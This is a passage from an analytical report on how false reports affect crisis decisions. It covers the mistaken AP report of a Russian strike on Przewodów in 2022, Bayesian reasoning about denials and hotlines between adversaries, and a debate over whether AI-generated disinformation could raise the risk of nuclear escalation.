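The rule is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. An estimate of 82 percent is not really different from one of 78, so a result that close to the threshold is a reason to look for a step that would do less harm if it proved mistaken. The calculation also assumes that the leader can quantify the harm of the worst outcome, which is hard when that outcome is a war.

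### Waiting at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland is in NATO, so a deliberate Russian attack could have led to a military response from the whole alliance. The first explanation to spread widely, that Russian missiles had crossed the border, was wrong.

It came from an Associated Press (AP) alert that cited one unnamed "senior U.S. intelligence official". The times below are in Washington time and come mostly from *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

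| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, shortly before 2 p.m. | AP reports that Russian missiles crossed into Poland |
| Minutes later | Fox News reports the same, citing a "senior U.S. official" |
| Tuesday evening | President Biden, in Indonesia, says a Russian attack is unlikely |
| Wednesday, shortly after midnight | AP warns newsrooms that three US officials contradict its report |
| Several hours after Biden spoke | NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, rules out a deliberate Russian attack |
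| Wednesday afternoon | AP replaces the story with a correction |

AP allows an anonymous source only if the person is reliable and in a position to know, and a manager approves, but these rules did not prevent the error. A press account quoted in *I can't imagine a US intelligence official would be wrong on this* (2022), a forum post, blamed the error on a ten-minute misunderstanding between AP journalists using Slack. AP later dismissed the reporter, according to Daily News (2022). Nothing was forged, and a search for older copies or signs of AI would not have caught the error.

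Other outlets made the claim look better supported than it was. Reuters repeated it and credited AP, and Fox cited an official who may have been the same person as AP's source. Some coverage was also misleadingly worded. CNN correctly wrote that Poland had confirmed a "Russian-made" missile but did not mention that Ukraine also uses Russian-made weapons. A CBS correspondent said on air that the missiles could have been Ukrainian, but the network's tweet about his report called the incident a Russian strike.

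Governments had better evidence. The University of Illinois (2022) reports that Polish authorities relied partly on a film that seemed to show the explosion and the missile's likely direction, and it cites Polish reporting on the crater, the fragments and radar data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that three American officials said early assessments pointed to a Ukrainian missile fired at an incoming Russian one. Those accounts do not explain what the American assessments were based on.

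Biden spoke after an emergency meeting with allied leaders at the G20 summit, within about half a day of the alert. He gave a likelihood and left the final answer open, so he would not have had to retract anything if the evidence had changed. Poland raised its military readiness, a reversible step that made sense whoever had fired the missile. Its government was slower to explain itself, and its early silence fed conspiracy theories. It could have avoided some of that by announcing the explosion and the deaths immediately, saying it did not yet know who was responsible, and giving a time for the next statement.

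Waiting was clearly right, because retaliating against Russia by mistake would have done far more harm than a night's delay. If it would have done 99 times as much harm, NATO needed to be 99 percent sure before retaliating, and one unnamed official's word could not make it that sure. But Przewodów was an easy case for waiting, because no more missiles landed in Poland that night. For leaders under continuing attack, every hour of checking would mean more damage.

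There is no public evidence that any government relied on the AP report. The false attribution reached major media, step 2 of the reach scale. Its source was an official, so a reader who relies on official statements to check press reports would have had no protection against it.

### Calling the adversary

Russia denied any involvement in the explosion at Przewodów, and it was true that Russia had not fired the missile. The denial probably persuaded few people, because Russia would have said the same if it had fired it. A denial is useful evidence only if a guilty government would be less likely to make it than an innocent one.

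Suppose a Pakistani commander thinks there is an even chance that India has begun an invasion, and calls an Indian officer to ask. The officer would certainly deny it if there were no invasion, and would deny it 95 percent of the time if there were one. After a denial, the chance of an invasion is still 49 percent. It is more informative to ask for an action that Pakistan can observe. Suppose the commander instead asks India to keep its aircraft on the ground for an hour, and India would agree 80 percent of the time if it were not invading but only 20 percent of the time if it were. If India agrees and Pakistani radar shows that it has complied, the chance of an invasion falls to 20 percent.

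India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors-general of military operations. Two calls on 10 May 2025 let both sides agree on a time to stop firing without either officer having to believe the other's account of the battle. Each side could then see for itself whether the firing had stopped.

The line is less useful for clearing up a false report. An Indian officer could say that no invasion was under way, but he could not confirm that a missile had been launched by mistake, as happened in March 2022, until he had heard about it himself. His denial of an invasion would also carry little weight while Indian television was announcing one.

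A third country can help when neither side trusts the other, as the United States could have done over the false report of a coup in Pakistan. An agency should decide before a crisis which foreign officials it would call about which kinds of claim, and keep their numbers up to date. It should also agree with those officials on how each side will prove who is calling. A dedicated line is harder to imitate than an ordinary phone call, which someone could fake with an AI-generated voice.

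A leader can also hear falsehoods directly from another leader. Vladimir Putin used a call with Trump in July 2026 to stress the disputed capture of Kostyantynivka. After such a call, the briefer has to ask what the other leader said and treat it as an unchecked claim from an interested source.

### The nuclear argument

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear and cyber security, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026 that AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. According to Drollette's *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (2026), the mechanisms Lin lists are more disinformation, overloaded analysts, shorter decision times and the exploitation of human and institutional weaknesses. Analysts would have to treat a flood of plausible but false leads as potentially real. Synthetic material would shape early assessments and crisis briefings,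 "often with more impact than traditional intelligence", Lin writes in *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased* (2026), an excerpt published by the Genetic Literacy Project.

Early assessments matter because leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War* notes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and had time to discard them. The article is mostly sceptical that AI will start a nuclear war, but it says deepfakes have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. Trump's call about the carrier supports this, since he seems to have been misled at least for a few minutes.

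Lin's evidence for the later steps is weaker. His three hypothetical scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise, according to Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 23rd 2026* (2026). Supporting the claim that synthetic material often outweighs traditional intelligence would require records of what leaders read and why they acted, and no such records are public. The closest thing to a measurement of overload is the Indian defence chief's unexplained estimate of the time his forces spent countering fake news in May 2025.

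Drollette gives a real case that supports Lin. In October 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to use a "dirty bomb", an explosive that spreads radioactive material. The researcher Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the claim and justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. If so, a nuclear power deliberately spread a falsehood to intimidate others. That is dangerous, but it is different from a leader being deceived into using nuclear weapons.

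The main reason to doubt that a fake could cause a launch is that nuclear forces have their own warning systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes how the United States uses sensors and networks on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space to detect an attack. A fake video of a missile launch posted on X would not make a missile appear on radar. A president who saw the video could ask whether the satellites had detected anything, much as Trump asked the general about the carrier.

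Those systems can fail as well. In November 1979, someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported an attack. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin points out that a realistic tape contains all the sensor data expected in a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond that data to recognise the mistake. Public information can help at such a moment. A surprise attack is less believable if the other country's leader is opening a factory on live television, but fabricated information could take away that reassurance.

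False reports could also change how officers interpret a sensor alarm. Suppose a certain alarm is 100 times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. If officers thought the chance of an attack that hour was 1 in 100,000 before the alarm, it would raise their estimate to only about 0.1 percent. If a day of false reports had already convinced them that the chance was 1 in 100, the same alarm would raise it to about 50 percent. This is the most plausible way for false public material to affect a launch decision, although a real crisis would also raise officers' expectations, probably by more than the false material would.

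Human control is a weaker safeguard against this than it sounds. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to a 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. Those promises limit what a machine may decide, but they don't stop a person from believing something false. Still, a human can doubt an alarm, call someone and wait, and those are the abilities that matter in Lin's scenarios.

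Some nuclear decisions depend more on open sources than others. No government publishes the details, so the entries below are judgements based on how officials and researchers describe the process.

| Decision | Usual time | Main evidence | Role of open sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning of incoming missiles | Minutes | Satellites and radars | Very small; they affect expectations beforehand |
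| Raise the alert level or disperse weapons | Hours to days | Secret and open reporting | Moderate, especially for news of a coup or mobilisation |
| Use nuclear weapons first to stop an invasion | Hours to weeks | Reports from a country's own forces, with other intelligence | Small to moderate; greater if communications fail |
| Attack conventional targets near nuclear forces | Hours to weeks | Mostly secret reporting | Small for choosing targets, larger for judging the other side's intentions |
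| Make a public nuclear threat | Whatever the leader takes | Anything the leader believes | Potentially decisive |

Only the last row has a known case, Asif's warning in 2016. The lack of known cases in the other rows, even from May 2025, is somewhat reassuring, but governments would try to keep such a case secret.

Lin is therefore right that false material could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, although, as his critics say, it is very unlikely to cause a launch by itself. The greater risk is in the hours and days before anyone considers a launch, when leaders are deciding whether to raise an alert and trying to establish who is in command on the other side and whether an invasion has begun. Checking the material at that stage can still change the outcome.

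More time to decide would also help. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan arrive within minutes, but a government that has decided to confirm a nuclear explosion before retaliating does not have to choose its response in that time, provided enough of its weapons would survive the first strike.
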